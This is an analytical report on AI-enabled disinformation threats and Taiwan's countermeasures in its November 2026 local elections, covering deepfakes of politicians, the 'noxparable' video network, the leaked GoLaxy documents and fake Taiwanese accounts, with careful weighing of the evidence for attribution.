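# Taiwan's defences against AI interference in its November 2026 local elections

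## The November 2026 local elections and the warning about AI

Taiwan held local elections on Saturday 28 November 2026. The People's Republic of China claims the self-governing democracy as its territory, and Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has long accused Beijing of trying to sway the island's votes. In 2026 that accusation came to focus on artificial intelligence (AI). On 16 August the DPP warned that Beijing could use AI to target voters, pose as Taiwanese social media users and release faked recordings shortly before the vote. Beijing denied any interference. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), had said in February that it opposed outside interference, but in August its leaders accused the DPP of making up stories to help a struggling campaign.

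### What was up for election

The vote is called "nine-in-one" because Taiwan elects nine kinds of local official on one day every four years, from mayors to village chiefs. Taipei Times (2026) reported in February that six big cities (Taipei, New Taipei, Taoyuan, Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung) would elect mayors and councillors. The other 16 counties and cities would elect their own chiefs and councillors, along with borough wardens and other local representatives.

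Most attention goes to the races for the 22 mayors and county chiefs. In 2022 the KMT won 14 of those posts and the DPP five, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow*. In 2018 the KMT won 15, up from six in 2014, as Taipei Times (2018) reported. The DPP has held the presidency since 2016, but it went into the 2026 campaign after two heavy local defeats in a row.

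None of these officials sets policy toward China, and local matters such as housing and patronage used to decide most of the races. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Why Taiwan’s 2026 Local Elections Will be Key to PRC Cognitive Warfare* describes how voters have come to follow national party loyalties as Taiwanese politics has polarised, while the local factions that once delivered votes have lost power. The winners also gain a platform before the 2028 presidential election. 洪 (2026) notes in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* that Taipei's city hall in particular has a reputation as a springboard to the presidency.

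Beijing treats local election results as a verdict on its own policy, at least when they are favourable. After the KMT's win in 2018, a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office said the outcome showed that most Taiwanese wanted to keep the benefits of peaceful cross-strait relations. The 2022 vote is a reason to be cautious about such readings. The DPP campaigned that year on national security and resistance to Beijing and suffered its worst local result in years, and then-President Tsai Ing-wen resigned as party chair.

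The Global Taiwan Institute adds that some analysts think local races are easier to interfere in than national ones, because information is scattered over many small contests and an operation is more likely to go unnoticed. 中央社's *全國選舉假訊息共受理251件 直轄市長占14件* (2026) reports that police took up 251 cases of election disinformation between 1 January and 16 November 2026, of which 78 concerned candidates for village or borough chief and 14 concerned candidates for mayor in the six big cities. Because there are thousands of village chiefs and only six such mayors, the big mayoral races still drew far more cases on average than village races did. The count includes domestic smears and anonymous leaflets, so it does not measure foreign activity or the use of AI.

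### Where the parties stand on China

The DPP rejects Beijing's claim to Taiwan and wants closer ties with countries such as the United States and Japan. The KMT favours more engagement with Beijing but rejects the label "pro-China". It bases its dealings with Beijing on the "1992 consensus", a tacit understanding that there is one China, with each side free to define "China".

Cheng Li-wun, who won the KMT chair in late 2025, has sharpened the contrast. Taiwan News reported that observers considered her the most pro-Chinese candidate in that race. In April 2026 she met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Mainland Affairs Council, which handles Taiwan's policy toward China, objected that she had framed relations across the strait as an internal Chinese matter. According to Focus Taiwan, it warned that this could cost Taiwan foreign support, including arms sales. In July, Focus Taiwan's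 *KMT rallies candidates ahead of 2026 local elections* (2026) reported that the KMT had stood aside in Hsinchu City and Chiayi City to help a smaller opposition party, the Taiwan People's Party.

### The road to the August warning

Taiwan's security services expected interference long before August. In October 2025 a deputy director of the National Security Bureau (NSB), the island's main intelligence agency, announced an election security project. He described old methods: secret money transfers, support for local collaborators, and hospitality tours to China. On 24 February 2026 the bureau said it had formed a task force at President William Lai's request. Lai expected disinformation, fake polls, election gambling, and tourism and trade incentives, according to Taipei Times (2026). Neither list, as newspapers reported it, included AI, although the NSB had reported in January that Chinese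 companies were using AI to make realistic videos.

Earlier in February, Chinese officials held their annual conference on Taiwan policy in Beijing. Unnamed sources told Taiwanese reporters that the meeting would set up a special task force for the local elections. Wang Huning, the fourth-ranked leader of the Chinese Communist Party, publicly promised firm support for "patriotic pro-reunification forces" in Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2026). The KMT issued its statement against interference by external actors in response to these reports of Chinese preparations. In April the NSB again warned of Chinese plans (*China ready to interfere in local elections*, Taipei Times, 2026).

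A second round of reports came in August from Beidaihe, the seaside resort where China's leaders meet each summer. In *How Might China Disrupt Taiwan's Local Elections?*, Li and Ayers summarised Taiwanese media reports that Beijing would court Washington with purchases and trade, try to block new arms sales to Taiwan, and back friendly forces in the coming elections. On 12 August Lai, the president and DPP chair, told a party meeting in Kaohsiung that Beidaihe had produced a very serious order, including to strengthen a "fifth column" in Taiwan. He added that faked audio and video would probably follow.

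### What the DPP warned of

The DPP's China affairs department posted its warning on Facebook on Sunday 16 August, nearly fifteen weeks before the vote. The fullest account is 台灣好新聞's *中共把2026九合一選舉列為對台工作關鍵！ 民進黨曝AI介選「精準投放、身分偽裝」新招* (2026). The department started from the Beidaihe reports, recalled the spread of disinformation around the 2018 local elections and the AI-made material of the 2024 presidential race, and then named three ways in which AI would raise the danger in 2026:

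- *Precise targeting.* Operators analyse personal data, social media interactions and online behaviour to learn what different voters like. They then write political messages to suit a given age group, occupation, region or political leaning.
- *Disguise.* AI imitates Taiwanese phrasing, tone and local concerns, which lets operators run fake accounts and invented characters and slip into online groups. Foreign messaging then looks like the opinion of ordinary Taiwanese.
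- *A last-minute ambush.* A few days or even hours before voting, someone releases a faked recording, video, endorsement or scandal, and the candidate has no time left to rebut it.

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while hiding who runs them. The accounts may post nothing false, since the deception is about who is speaking. A Taiwanese prankster can make a deepfake, and a domestic campaign team can run a hidden network, so finding either one does not settle attribution, meaning who made or directed it.

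The department also described the methods as parts of what it called a supply chain for interference. At the front end, operators collect Taiwanese public opinion, voter data and trending topics. In the middle, local collaborators, social media accounts and content platforms spread the messages. At the back end, analysts measure the messages' reach and emotional effect, and the operators adjust. Commercial advertisers work in much the same way, and AI makes each cycle cheaper and faster. The department offered no evidence that such a chain was being used against any race in 2026, but some parts of it do exist. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that sells influence operations, show it gathering data on Taiwanese politicians and sorting people by their political stance.

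The department advised voters to follow "three don'ts and one check". The don'ts were not to rush to believe material of unknown origin, material meant to stir emotion, or material whose original they could not find. The check was to look at the original source and compare it with the findings of trusted media and fact-checkers. 簡 (2026), in *AI假冒台灣網友帶風向 民進黨點名中國介選3大手法再升級*, also lists what the department asked of the government: better forensic examination of deepfakes, labels and tracing for AI content, cooperation between ministries, and stronger protection of election systems and personal data. Above all, the department wanted a shorter time between the discovery of a fake and its public correction.

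A week later, on 23 August, the same department warned people in Taiwan that they could face up to 15 years in prison if they took instructions, money or hospitality from the Chinese Communist Party and then organised tours, canvassed, made fake polls or spread propaganda. Informants could earn up to NT$20 million, according to 大纪元's *台年底九合一大选 民进党示警：勿助中共介选* (2026).

The department's August post cited media reports about a closed meeting at Beidaihe for the claim that Beijing had made the local elections a key test of its Taiwan policy. The post's claim that AI could serve the three methods is much better supported and does not depend on those reports. Sze-Fung Lee, an independent researcher on Chinese hybrid warfare, told Radio Free Asia that she expected deepfakes, coordinated inauthentic behaviour and more precise targeting in November because AI had appeared repeatedly in earlier elections.

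### The agencies and their timetable

Four public bodies share most of the defensive work. The Central Election Commission (CEC) runs the elections and can fine online platforms under the election law. It also took on assessing suspected deepfakes that candidates report and passing confirmed cases to the platforms. The Ministry of Digital Affairs is the government's contact with those platforms on AI labels and deepfake reports.

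The Criminal Investigation Bureau, a national police unit, examines suspected deepfakes and investigates election disinformation. By 16 November police had sent 145 of their 251 cases, involving 193 people, to prosecutors. The NSB watches for foreign operations and provides most official figures on Chinese online activity.

The NSB's task force was almost six months old when the DPP gave its warning, so not all of the defence followed from that warning. The CEC's own task force and its reporting platform for candidates came later, and the commission was still setting them up in late August, Radio Free Asia reported. By 20 October national security officials were describing a task-force arrangement that worked with Meta and other platforms against fake accounts, according to 三立新聞網's *習近平伸手介選／「深偽、反串帳號」亂大選！國安官員揭台灣反制手段*. By 11 November, 17 days before the vote, police were telling people who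 found fakes of themselves to apply for a forensic examination and to use a reporting website to get the material taken down, according to 三立新聞網's *候選人根本沒說過！AI深偽影片盯上選舉 警狂抓「219件、176人送辦」*.

### Denials, and the DPP's own interest

Beijing's answer hardly changed during the year. On 14 January Zhu Fenglian, a spokesperson for the Taiwan Affairs Office, called the slogan "resist China, protect Taiwan" a habitual election trick of the DPP, according to the translation in Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*. On 4 November she said the DPP was inventing claims of interference to hide its failures in government and cheat voters out of their ballots, according to *民进党当局诬称大陆“介选” 国台办：目的是骗取选票*, a report by 尚 and 陆 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua.

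Her sharpest reply came on 19 August, three days after the DPP's post, when a reporter said Lai had called the local results an indicator of whether China's Taiwan strategy had worked. She answered that, by that logic, the mainland must have interfered whenever the DPP loses and never when it wins. 凤凰卫视's *赖清德炒作“大陆介选”谬论，国台办答凤凰记者问* (2026) reports the exchange. Her criticism of Lai's measure was fair, because a party can lose a mayoral race for any number of local reasons, and the result alone cannot show foreign interference. But this does not support the denial itself, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's open promise of support for one side of Taiwanese politics. Open support is different from covert deepfakes, and evidence about those has to come from investigations such as the one into a China-linked network that the BBC and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter published just before the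 vote, as 洪 recounts.

KMT politicians attacked the DPP's evidence. Their August remarks appear in *选情告急，民进党再炒作“大陆介选”，在野党痛斥：有证据就拿出来，编故事非常可耻* (陈, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which had an incentive to pick the harshest lines. Hsiao Hsu-tsen, a KMT vice chairman, told the government to investigate and produce proof or else stop dragging the opposition into its stories. Ko Chih-en, the KMT's candidate for mayor of Kaohsiung, criticised Lai for using his 12 August speech to dismiss as fake a poll that put the DPP's candidate less than one percentage point ahead of her. She asked whether only a double-digit DPP lead counted as real public opinion.

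Ko's complaint shows how the DPP stood to gain. A party that has taught voters to expect Chinese fakes can dismiss a bad poll or an embarrassing recording, even a genuine one. The DPP also needed help. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Radio Free Asia that the KMT was projected to win more counties, though the DPP could mount a serious challenge in several. According to Brookings' *What lessons can Taiwan share with the world on election interference?*, critics already voiced this suspicion around the 2024 elections, when they mocked "cognitive warfare" as a label the DPP applied to any information it disliked.

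The danger may be real even if someone has a motive to exaggerate it, and Yang himself thought Taiwan had legitimate reason to worry. Warnings have also come from outside the DPP. During the KMT's leadership race in October 2025, KMT commentator Jaw Shaw-kong alleged that AI-generated content and new accounts with foreign addresses were attacking the moderate candidate, Hau Lung-bin, and promoting Cheng, who won. The NSB later counted more than 1,200 TikTok and YouTube videos that overseas accounts had made about the race.

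## Faked recordings and videos of politicians

The DPP warned in August of a last-minute ambush, which would depend on a convincing fake of a real politician. Such fakes had been appearing in Taiwanese politics for three years by then. Shortly before the 2026 vote, BBC Verify (the BBC's fact-checking team) and The Reporter described a China-linked network that had put out more than 500 fake videos. This looked little like an ambush, because the videos came out over many months and nobody can have expected viewers to believe some of them, such as the one of the president in a McDonald's uniform.

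### How the fakes are made

Voice-cloning software is already trained on speech from many people, so it needs only a sample of one person's voice to copy their pitch, accent and rhythm. The forger types a script, and the software reads it in that voice. Politicians' voices are easy to clone because so much of their speech is public, as the fact-checker 陳 pointed out in *【謠言風向球】選舉傳言新招! 用AI生成的政治影音 再用假帳號擴散*, a Taiwan FactCheck Center article from the run-up to the January 2024 presidential election.

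Face replacement software tracks the angle and expression of a face in each frame of an existing video and paints another person's face over it to match, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The most widely shared fake of Puma Shen, the DPP's 2026 candidate for mayor of Taipei, put his face on a man taking drugs. A more limited version of the technique redraws only a politician's mouth, so that the lips fit a cloned voice.

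Forgers can also fake a politician's voice without showing him speaking. 陳 describes a 52-second clip in which Lai's faked voice narrates edited news footage, raising suspicions of corruption in his own party's handling of the pandemic. Viewers cannot check the voice against lip movements because the clip doesn't show him speaking. Audio alone also resembles a leak, and 陳 observed that it gives listeners the illusion of having obtained a secret, even when they cannot tell whether the recording is real.

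An AI presenter is a fictional newsreader or influencer. Software generates the face and voice, and the forger supplies the script. Such a video is not strictly a deepfake because the presenter doesn't impersonate a real person, and proving that the presenter is artificial does not disprove what the script says. AI presenters appeal to forgers because they make it easy to produce many videos. Once the presenter exists, each new video requires little more than a new script, which AI can also write.

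Less than a month before the January 2024 election, most of the audiovisual disinformation covered in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing* (2023) still came from photo editing or from real videos in a false context. In November 2023 someone cut the word "not" from a livestream of Lai discussing a possible alliance between the KMT and the Taiwan People's Party, which reversed his meaning. The picture jumped at three points in the 27-second clip, and in many places his lips did not match the words. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found the original broadcast on several news channels and compared it with the clip. Law enforcement had already spotted the clip, and the platform removed it before it spread widely.

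The fact-checkers could make that comparison because an original existed, but a supposed recording of a closed meeting has no public original to check against. Voters who follow the DPP's advice to distrust material whose source they cannot find would have to distrust every leak, including genuine ones.

### Why the last days matter

A candidate can deny a recording within minutes, but a candidate who really said the words might deny them too. Voters therefore need someone else to examine the recording, which takes time.

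Under Taiwan's election law, a candidate can ask the police for a forensic examination of a suspected fake and, if the police confirm it is fake, demand that platforms remove it (Lin, 2026, *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*). The platforms then have two days to comply. If someone had released a fake on Thursday 26 November and the police had confirmed it that evening, a platform could have left it up until Saturday evening, after the polls had closed, and still met the deadline.

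Platforms can act much faster than that. In early November, Meta took down a faked recording of Shen's voice 73 minutes after it was reported, according to SETN's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息* (2026). But removing a recording does not undo the impression it made on people who already heard it, or delete the copies they saved or sent to friends.

Checking whether a recording is fake has sometimes taken far longer than removing it. GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan’s Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* quotes Caro Kriel, chief executive of the Thomson Foundation, a media development charity, as saying that one deepfake from the 2024 campaign took seven days to identify. With the same delay in 2026, a fake released in the final week of the campaign would not have been identified until after the vote.

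A forger who waits until Friday night to release a fake also leaves it only hours to spread. An account without followers will reach almost nobody in that time, so the forger needs accounts that already have an audience, or a well-known person willing to pass the fake on. Fake accounts are a poor substitute for either. 陳 found that the AI-made rumour videos of the 2024 campaign had little influence at that point, although large numbers of fake accounts were promoting them.

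### Earlier cases, 2023 to 2025

In mid-August 2023, while Lai was visiting Paraguay as vice-president, several Taiwanese newsrooms received an email offering the inside story of his stop in the United States. It came with a 58-second recording, supposedly from an internal Taiwan People's Party meeting. The speaker sounded a lot like Ko Wen-je, the party's chair and presidential candidate. The speaker described Lai's trip as a job interview and alleged, in broken and illogical sentences, that people could collect money for turning out to support him.

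The party immediately denied the recording and reported it to the authorities. On 25 August the Investigation Bureau, a national law enforcement agency, announced the result of testing it with deepfake-detection software. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023) describes the clip as the first AI-faked recording to appear before an election in Taiwan. The recording could have damaged two rivals, Lai as the subject of the gossip and Ko because he seemed to be spreading it. But the forger released it five months before the vote, which left plenty of time for a denial and an official finding.

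It is less certain that the recording of Terry Gou, a businessman who had hoped to run for president in 2024, was faked. Radio Free Asia reported that the DPP cited it in August 2026 as an example of AI-made material from that race, but only as a suspected fake.

The DPP's other example was *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, a 300-page e-book that falsely accused Tsai, then president, of sexual misconduct. It puzzled researchers at first. Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies foreign influence operations, remarked that nobody reads a book that a stranger spams to their email. Then dozens of videos appeared on Instagram and TikTok in which AI newsreaders and influencers read out short passages and cited the book as an authority. The researchers concluded, GIJN reports, that the book was "a script for generative AI videos".

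There is more evidence about who was behind the 2024 videos than about who faked Ko's voice. An unnamed Taiwanese security official told Taipei Times that the makers had used AI for the presenters and voice-overs, and that China might be responsible, according to Daily Maverick's *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan’s leader, report says* (2024). One anonymous official is weak evidence, but the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, did its own research. ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* describes at least two groups operating from China, one of them likely part of Spamouflage, the Chinese Communist Party's largest known network of inauthentic accounts. ASPI thought the operations probably had minimal impact on the integrity of the result, mainly because of Taiwan's resilient civil society.

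After the election, the forgers turned to lesser-known people. From October 2024, the Taiwan FactCheck Center saw large numbers of deepfakes of Taiwanese legislators and political commentators on TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. Most combined real footage with a fake voice. In one, which spread after Chinese military exercises on 14 October, the retired general Yu Pei-chen seemed to promise to surrender if Chinese troops landed. The video used footage from a political talk show, and his mouth moved unnaturally in it. Yu told the center that Chinese accounts had been making many fakes of him since May, when Beijing put him on a list of people to punish for supporting independence.

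Shen, then a DPP legislator, was already among the victims. Some later posts quoted the fakes as genuine statements, so people in Taiwan could read the invented words without seeing the video and its clumsy lip movements.

In July 2025, fake videos showed Tsai Ing-wen endorsing that year's recall campaign, in which voters decided whether to remove KMT legislators from office. The videos drew thousands of interactions, and experts and officials suspected a coordinated operation, possibly with Chinese links, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Tsai Ing-wen Used in Political Disinformation Campaign* (2025). The content alone is weak evidence of who made the videos. An opponent might have made them to embarrass the recall campaign, but an overeager supporter might just as well have made them to claim Tsai's endorsement.

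### The "noxparable" videos

The BBC and Reporter investigation is the most detailed public account of political deepfakes in the 2026 campaign. 洪, who summarised it for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk three days before the vote, reports more than 500 fake videos aimed at the DPP over the past year. Most of them carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. Since May 2025 they had collected tens of millions of views on the major social media platforms, more than half of them in the four months before the election.

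Tens of millions of views across 500 videos is an average of roughly 40,000 to 200,000 per video, although a few hits may account for much of the total. The total also doesn't measure how many voters saw the videos, because the same person can watch many clips and some viewers of Chinese-language videos live outside Taiwan.

Four months is less than a quarter of the period since May 2025, so the audience was growing quickly as the vote approached. One would expect this growth from an election operation, but also from any maker of political videos, since people watch more of them during a campaign.

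The main targets were President Lai, Shen and Tsai:

- *Lai.* Some videos spread the story that he holds a US green card and would abandon Taiwan if war broke out. The Presidential Office called this completely untrue. Others dressed him in children's clothes or in the McDonald's uniform.
- *Shen.* Besides running for Taipei's city hall, he is a longstanding critic of Beijing. He denied that the man in the drug video was him and took legal action. Fact-checkers examined the video and confirmed that it was a deepfake, as Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) reported on 8 November, when the Taipei race was very close.
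- *Tsai.* The makers put her into pop dance routines and revived the rumour that her doctorate from the London School of Economics (LSE) was fake. The LSE had confirmed in 2019 that the degree was genuine.

Only Shen was standing for election in November. Lai was halfway through his term as president, and Tsai had left office in 2024. A good part of the effort therefore went into damaging the DPP as a party, in races where its local candidates were campaigning on other issues. The experts whom the investigators consulted thought the operation also aimed to crowd out debate about policy, sharpen social divisions and weaken trust in democracy. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) cites experts who similarly say that disinformation can erode trust in the democratic system even if it does not directly change how people vote. They may well be right, but an effect on trust is much harder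 to test than an effect on votes, and an operation could succeed by that standard without winning anyone over.

The network's videos portrayed some KMT candidates favourably. 洪 gives the example of Ko Chih-en, the party's candidate for mayor of Kaohsiung. One video invented a classroom fight between her and Shen, who was running in a different city. The published findings do not suggest that Ko or her party had any part in this, but a candidate favoured by such videos still has to answer for her apparent link to the network.

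### The evidence for a Chinese link

The investigators described a network with links to China. They based this on the language, locations and working hours of the accounts that spread the videos, and on the accounts' ties to a company. Headlines in Taiwan made stronger claims than the investigators did. 洪's headline said that China itself was using deepfakes to interfere in the election, and SETN's *數千萬觀看！AI深偽片狂攻賴清德、沈伯洋 BBC找到背後「真正兇手」* (2026) said that the BBC had found the "real culprit".

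The best evidence is that some of the accounts had ties to Borderless, a Chinese firm that the NSB had previously accused of waging cognitive warfare against Taiwan. Because the firm is named, other investigators can look into its staff, customers and other work. But the ties cover only some of the accounts, and the NSB is an agency of the Taiwanese government, whose president was a main target of the videos. Its accusation may be correct, but it is not independent confirmation. Such a firm might also work for both private clients and the state.

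Many accounts posed as Taiwanese, but most of the locations shown for them were in mainland China or Hong Kong. This is strong evidence against their claimed identity, because people who want to pass for Taiwanese have no obvious reason to fake a mainland location. Many Taiwanese live and work in China, which could explain any single account, but this explanation becomes less plausible as the number of such accounts grows.

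The same accounts mixed simplified characters into their posts. Taiwan uses traditional characters, while simplified characters are standard in mainland China and Singapore and common in Malaysia. A Taiwanese user who copies a caption from Douyin will also paste in simplified characters. A single slip is therefore very weak evidence of a mainland origin, but repeated slips by accounts that claim to be in Taiwan are stronger evidence, especially when the accounts' locations support the same conclusion. This evidence will become less useful because AI tools convert and rewrite text easily, which lets careful operators avoid the mistake.

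Office-hours posting is the weakest of the four as evidence of Chinese involvement. Posts that cluster in the working day suggest that people were doing a job, so a lone hobbyist is unlikely. But Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China share a time zone, so a public relations firm in Taipei would leave the same pattern as a team in Beijing. SETN reported that Taiwanese security officials noted the same pattern in a separate network of content farms and Facebook pages that they traced to Beijing, but there too it could only support other evidence.

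The favourable treatment of KMT candidates adds almost nothing. Beijing prefers the KMT to the DPP, but so do millions of Taiwanese voters.

Together, these signs make a Chinese role in spreading the videos likely. A domestic prankster would have had to fake the locations and language slips and also acquire ties to a Chinese firm. The evidence about who made the videos is weaker. The watermark links the videos to one another, but the company ties, language, locations and hours all concern the accounts that shared them. A visible brand name is also unusual for a secret operation and more typical of a content creator who wants followers. The brand may have been a disguise, or a Chinese network may have promoted clips that someone else was making for money or fun. The findings as 洪 reports them fit either explanation, and neither would show that a Chinese official gave an order.

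*China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a case with more direct evidence, in which a Chinese content farm published a post with a line from an AI prompt still in it. The line called for an article of at most 500 words, in traditional characters, for a Taiwanese audience. Someone deleted it within two minutes, but it stayed in the editing history, where researchers led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it. Because the line specifies the intended audience, nobody has to infer it from posting times. The line does not identify who wrote it or who was paying. The public findings on "noxparable" include nothing comparable, such as a work order, a payment or an unmarked original file.

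### Deception, mockery and old rumours

The figure of 500 fake videos covers very different kinds of material. In July, King Meng-hua, who heads the technology law institute at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, argued in CNA's *AI深偽政治宣傳恐危害民主 學者籲建立揭露管理機制* (2026) that anyone who simulates another person's voice or image for political content should have to label it as AI-made, and that the law should set clearer penalties for fakes deliberately disguised as real statements.

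The drug video of Shen is a disguised fake, because it works only if viewers believe it is real. It loses most of its effect once an expert finds that it is fake. The same is true of the cloned voices of Shen and Ko Wen-je. Another example is a deepfake in which Yu Shyi-kun, a former speaker of Taiwan's legislature, seemed to criticise the DPP politician Wang Yi-chuan. Yu took legal action over it.

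People who spread such material need not belong to any network. On 7 June a man surnamed Wu reposted a defamatory fake image of Shen. Prosecutors deferred his prosecution for two years on condition that he attend legal education sessions, according to Taipei Times' *Man who reposted fake photo of Puma Shen granted deferred prosecution* (2026). A foreign or domestic forger could rely on people like Wu to distribute fakes for free.

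Mockery can work without deceiving anyone. Viewers can know that the clip of Tsai dancing in a pop video is fake and still find that it makes her look ridiculous, so a fact-checker who labels it fake tells them nothing new. This may partly explain why the Taiwanese fact-checking group FactLink considered AI-made influence content in the 2025 recall campaign harder to debunk than disinformation and more dangerous for democracy, as TaiwanPlus' *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan’s Democracy* reports. "More dangerous" is a strong claim, because ridicule is an ordinary part of democratic politics, and Taiwanese satirists produced plenty of it in 2026. Wei Chun-yu, a satirist affiliated with the KMT, released a video about a cooking-oil scandal in July. In October, the team behind a hit from the recall campaign released new satirical shorts, including one aimed at Shen,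 according to Lianhe Zaobao's *从助选到介选 AI如何改变选战？* (2026).

The clip of Lai in a McDonald's uniform would be unremarkable if a Taiwanese comedian had posted it under their own name. It could be deceptive if the account posting it pretends to be Taiwanese and a team is paid to make the joke look popular. Examining the video cannot detect the false identity or the paid promotion.

The videos about Tsai's doctorate use AI to repeat a false claim that had already circulated for years. As with the e-book, showing that the presenter or picture is artificial does not disprove the claim, so the correction has to address the claim itself. In such cases, the correction already exists. The LSE's statement was seven years old by the time of the vote, and anyone could have reposted it the same day.

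The DPP's August warning fits the deceptive fakes best, since the drug video is a faked scandal about a leading candidate. The timing did not match the prediction, because fact-checkers had exposed that video at least 20 days before the vote and Meta had removed the cloned voice of Shen even earlier. The warning also predicted accounts posing as Taiwanese, and the "noxparable" network had many of them. The three methods the DPP warned of did not include open mockery or recycled rumours, although the party did mention the e-book videos as a precedent.

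## Fake Taiwanese accounts and messages aimed at chosen voters

Many of the accounts that spread the "noxparable" videos posed as Taiwanese, and such accounts can mislead people even without fake videos. In August, the DPP warned of a more ambitious operation that studies voters, writes messages for particular groups, runs such accounts and adjusts to the results.

The most detailed plan for such an operation comes from GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents leaked in 2025. During 2026, researchers, Meta and the Taiwanese government found suspicious social media accounts. The published findings do not show that GoLaxy ran them, so its documents are better evidence of what Chinese firms want to do than of what happened in the campaign.

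### The GoLaxy documents

A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, researchers at Vanderbilt University in the United States, revealed the 399 pages of GoLaxy documents in August 2025. Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that he was very sceptical when Goldstein first showed him the files. The university has since put them online, and *The GoLaxy Documents* presents them as evidence that journalists and the public can examine directly. Doublethink Lab, the Taiwanese research group, analysed the material on Taiwan, and newspapers reported the results in March 2026.

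According to an August 2025 New York Times report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, GoLaxy advertises that it gathers data and analyses public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government, but privately claims in the documents that it can reshape public opinion on the government's behalf. The product it says can do this is called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro.

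Some of the material is a pitch, apparently written for senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. People seeking money for a system have reason to make it look more finished than it is, so the claims in the pitch deserve less trust than the working files.

The documents also list clients. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) names four of them: China's internet regulator, a science commission of the Central Military Commission, a military unit in Fuzhou that oversees psychological operations against Taiwan, and the Taiwan Affairs Office, whose spokesperson accused the DPP of inventing Chinese interference.

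The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) notes that GoLaxy denies being affiliated with any government agency, and Defense One found no public confirmation of direct government control. A private contractor can still work for the state, so this is consistent with GoLaxy's client list. But the list is the company's own claim, and it does not show what each client bought. The Taiwan Affairs Office might have paid for fake accounts, or only for reports on Taiwanese opinion.

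GoLaxy is one of many companies that monitor and steer opinion online. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, traces the industry to Chinese officials' worries about criticism at home. In 2016 the central government made agencies at every level responsible for responding quickly to outbreaks of public anger, so courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices all began to buy monitoring services. No single company dominates the market, and many of GoLaxy's competitors also advertise security and military clients. Other firms might therefore have sold an operation in Taiwan that looks like GoLaxy's work.

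### Collecting data on people and topics

GoLaxy's Taiwan database held 170 detailed files on politicians, including Lai and Tsai, that listed their party, career, birthplace, education and religion. It also covered 75 political parties, 1,478 companies, about 13,000 religious groups and nearly 24,000 civic organisations. According to Taipei Times (2026), a user could search it for politicians in the DPP's camp who organised campaigns against China in a particular place, or for those in the KMT's camp who controlled important positions. Searching by place would be useful in local elections, although GoLaxy built the system well before the 2026 campaign.

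The most alarming item is a set of about 23 million household registration records from non-public databases. Taiwan has a population of about 23 million, so the records may cover nearly everyone, though some could be out of date or duplicated. A household register shows who lives where, but not how they vote, what worries them or which social media accounts they use. An operator would need all of that missing information to send each group of voters its own message.

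The parts of the documents on political views concern far fewer people. In one project, GoLaxy aimed to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people mentioned in them into four groups, each with at least 1,000 key people: hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective ones. The database also marked about 5,000 social media accounts as targets. These are politicians, commentators and other people who make the news, and an operator might want to attack them, court them or copy their followers' language. Such prominent people are a very different target from the age groups, occupations and regions in the DPP's warning.

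GoLaxy's account of its work on Hong Kong also emphasises finding people whom others listen to, which takes less work than profiling every member of the public. The company claimed to have filtered 180,000 Twitter users there around the time of the 2020 national security law, and to have identified about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders.

Benson (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, argues that AI changes what such collections can be used for, because software can now profile individuals on a scale that once required huge numbers of analysts. This is plausible, since by late 2026 anyone with a commercial language model can have it read 50,000 articles and note each person's attitude to China. Data that links voters' names to their opinions is harder to get, and the reported parts of the documents do not show that GoLaxy had it for ordinary Taiwanese.

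### Writing in a Taiwanese voice

GoPro's writing tools were supposed to draft text, rewrite it in several styles and tailor it to a chosen audience. A related project was supposed to simulate how target audiences think and talk, then create at least 100 virtual characters to converse with them in Mandarin, English and Hoklo (commonly called Taiwanese). The characters would use text, photographs, audio and video in at least ten scripted situations.

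Newspapers disagree about how far this project got. Taipei Times reported that GoLaxy had created the characters, while The Online Citizen described a plan to generate them. Both relied on Doublethink Lab's analysis of the same documents. The Online Citizen's account is safer to rely on because it claims less. A plan for 100 characters shows what GoLaxy intended, but only working characters or records of their conversations would show that the company could carry it out.

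Ohlberg points out that Chinese firms have few staff who write foreign languages well, and that generative AI helps them make up for this shortage. This help matters less in Taiwan than in Japan or the United States, since a writer in Beijing already shares a written language with readers in Taipei. Smaller details reveal that the writer is not from Taiwan, such as the characters, the vocabulary, or the name of a bus route or night market. Hoklo is a larger obstacle, which may be why GoLaxy listed it separately.

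Austin Wang's team found an AI prompt left by mistake in a post from a content farm, a site that publishes large numbers of cheap articles to attract readers. The prompt is better evidence of actual AI use than anything in GoLaxy's plans. Jao reports that it set the length, audience and script, and asked for a rewrite that preserved historical accuracy. So whoever wrote it wanted existing material to read as if it had been written for Taiwan and, at least in that prompt, was not asking for an invented story.

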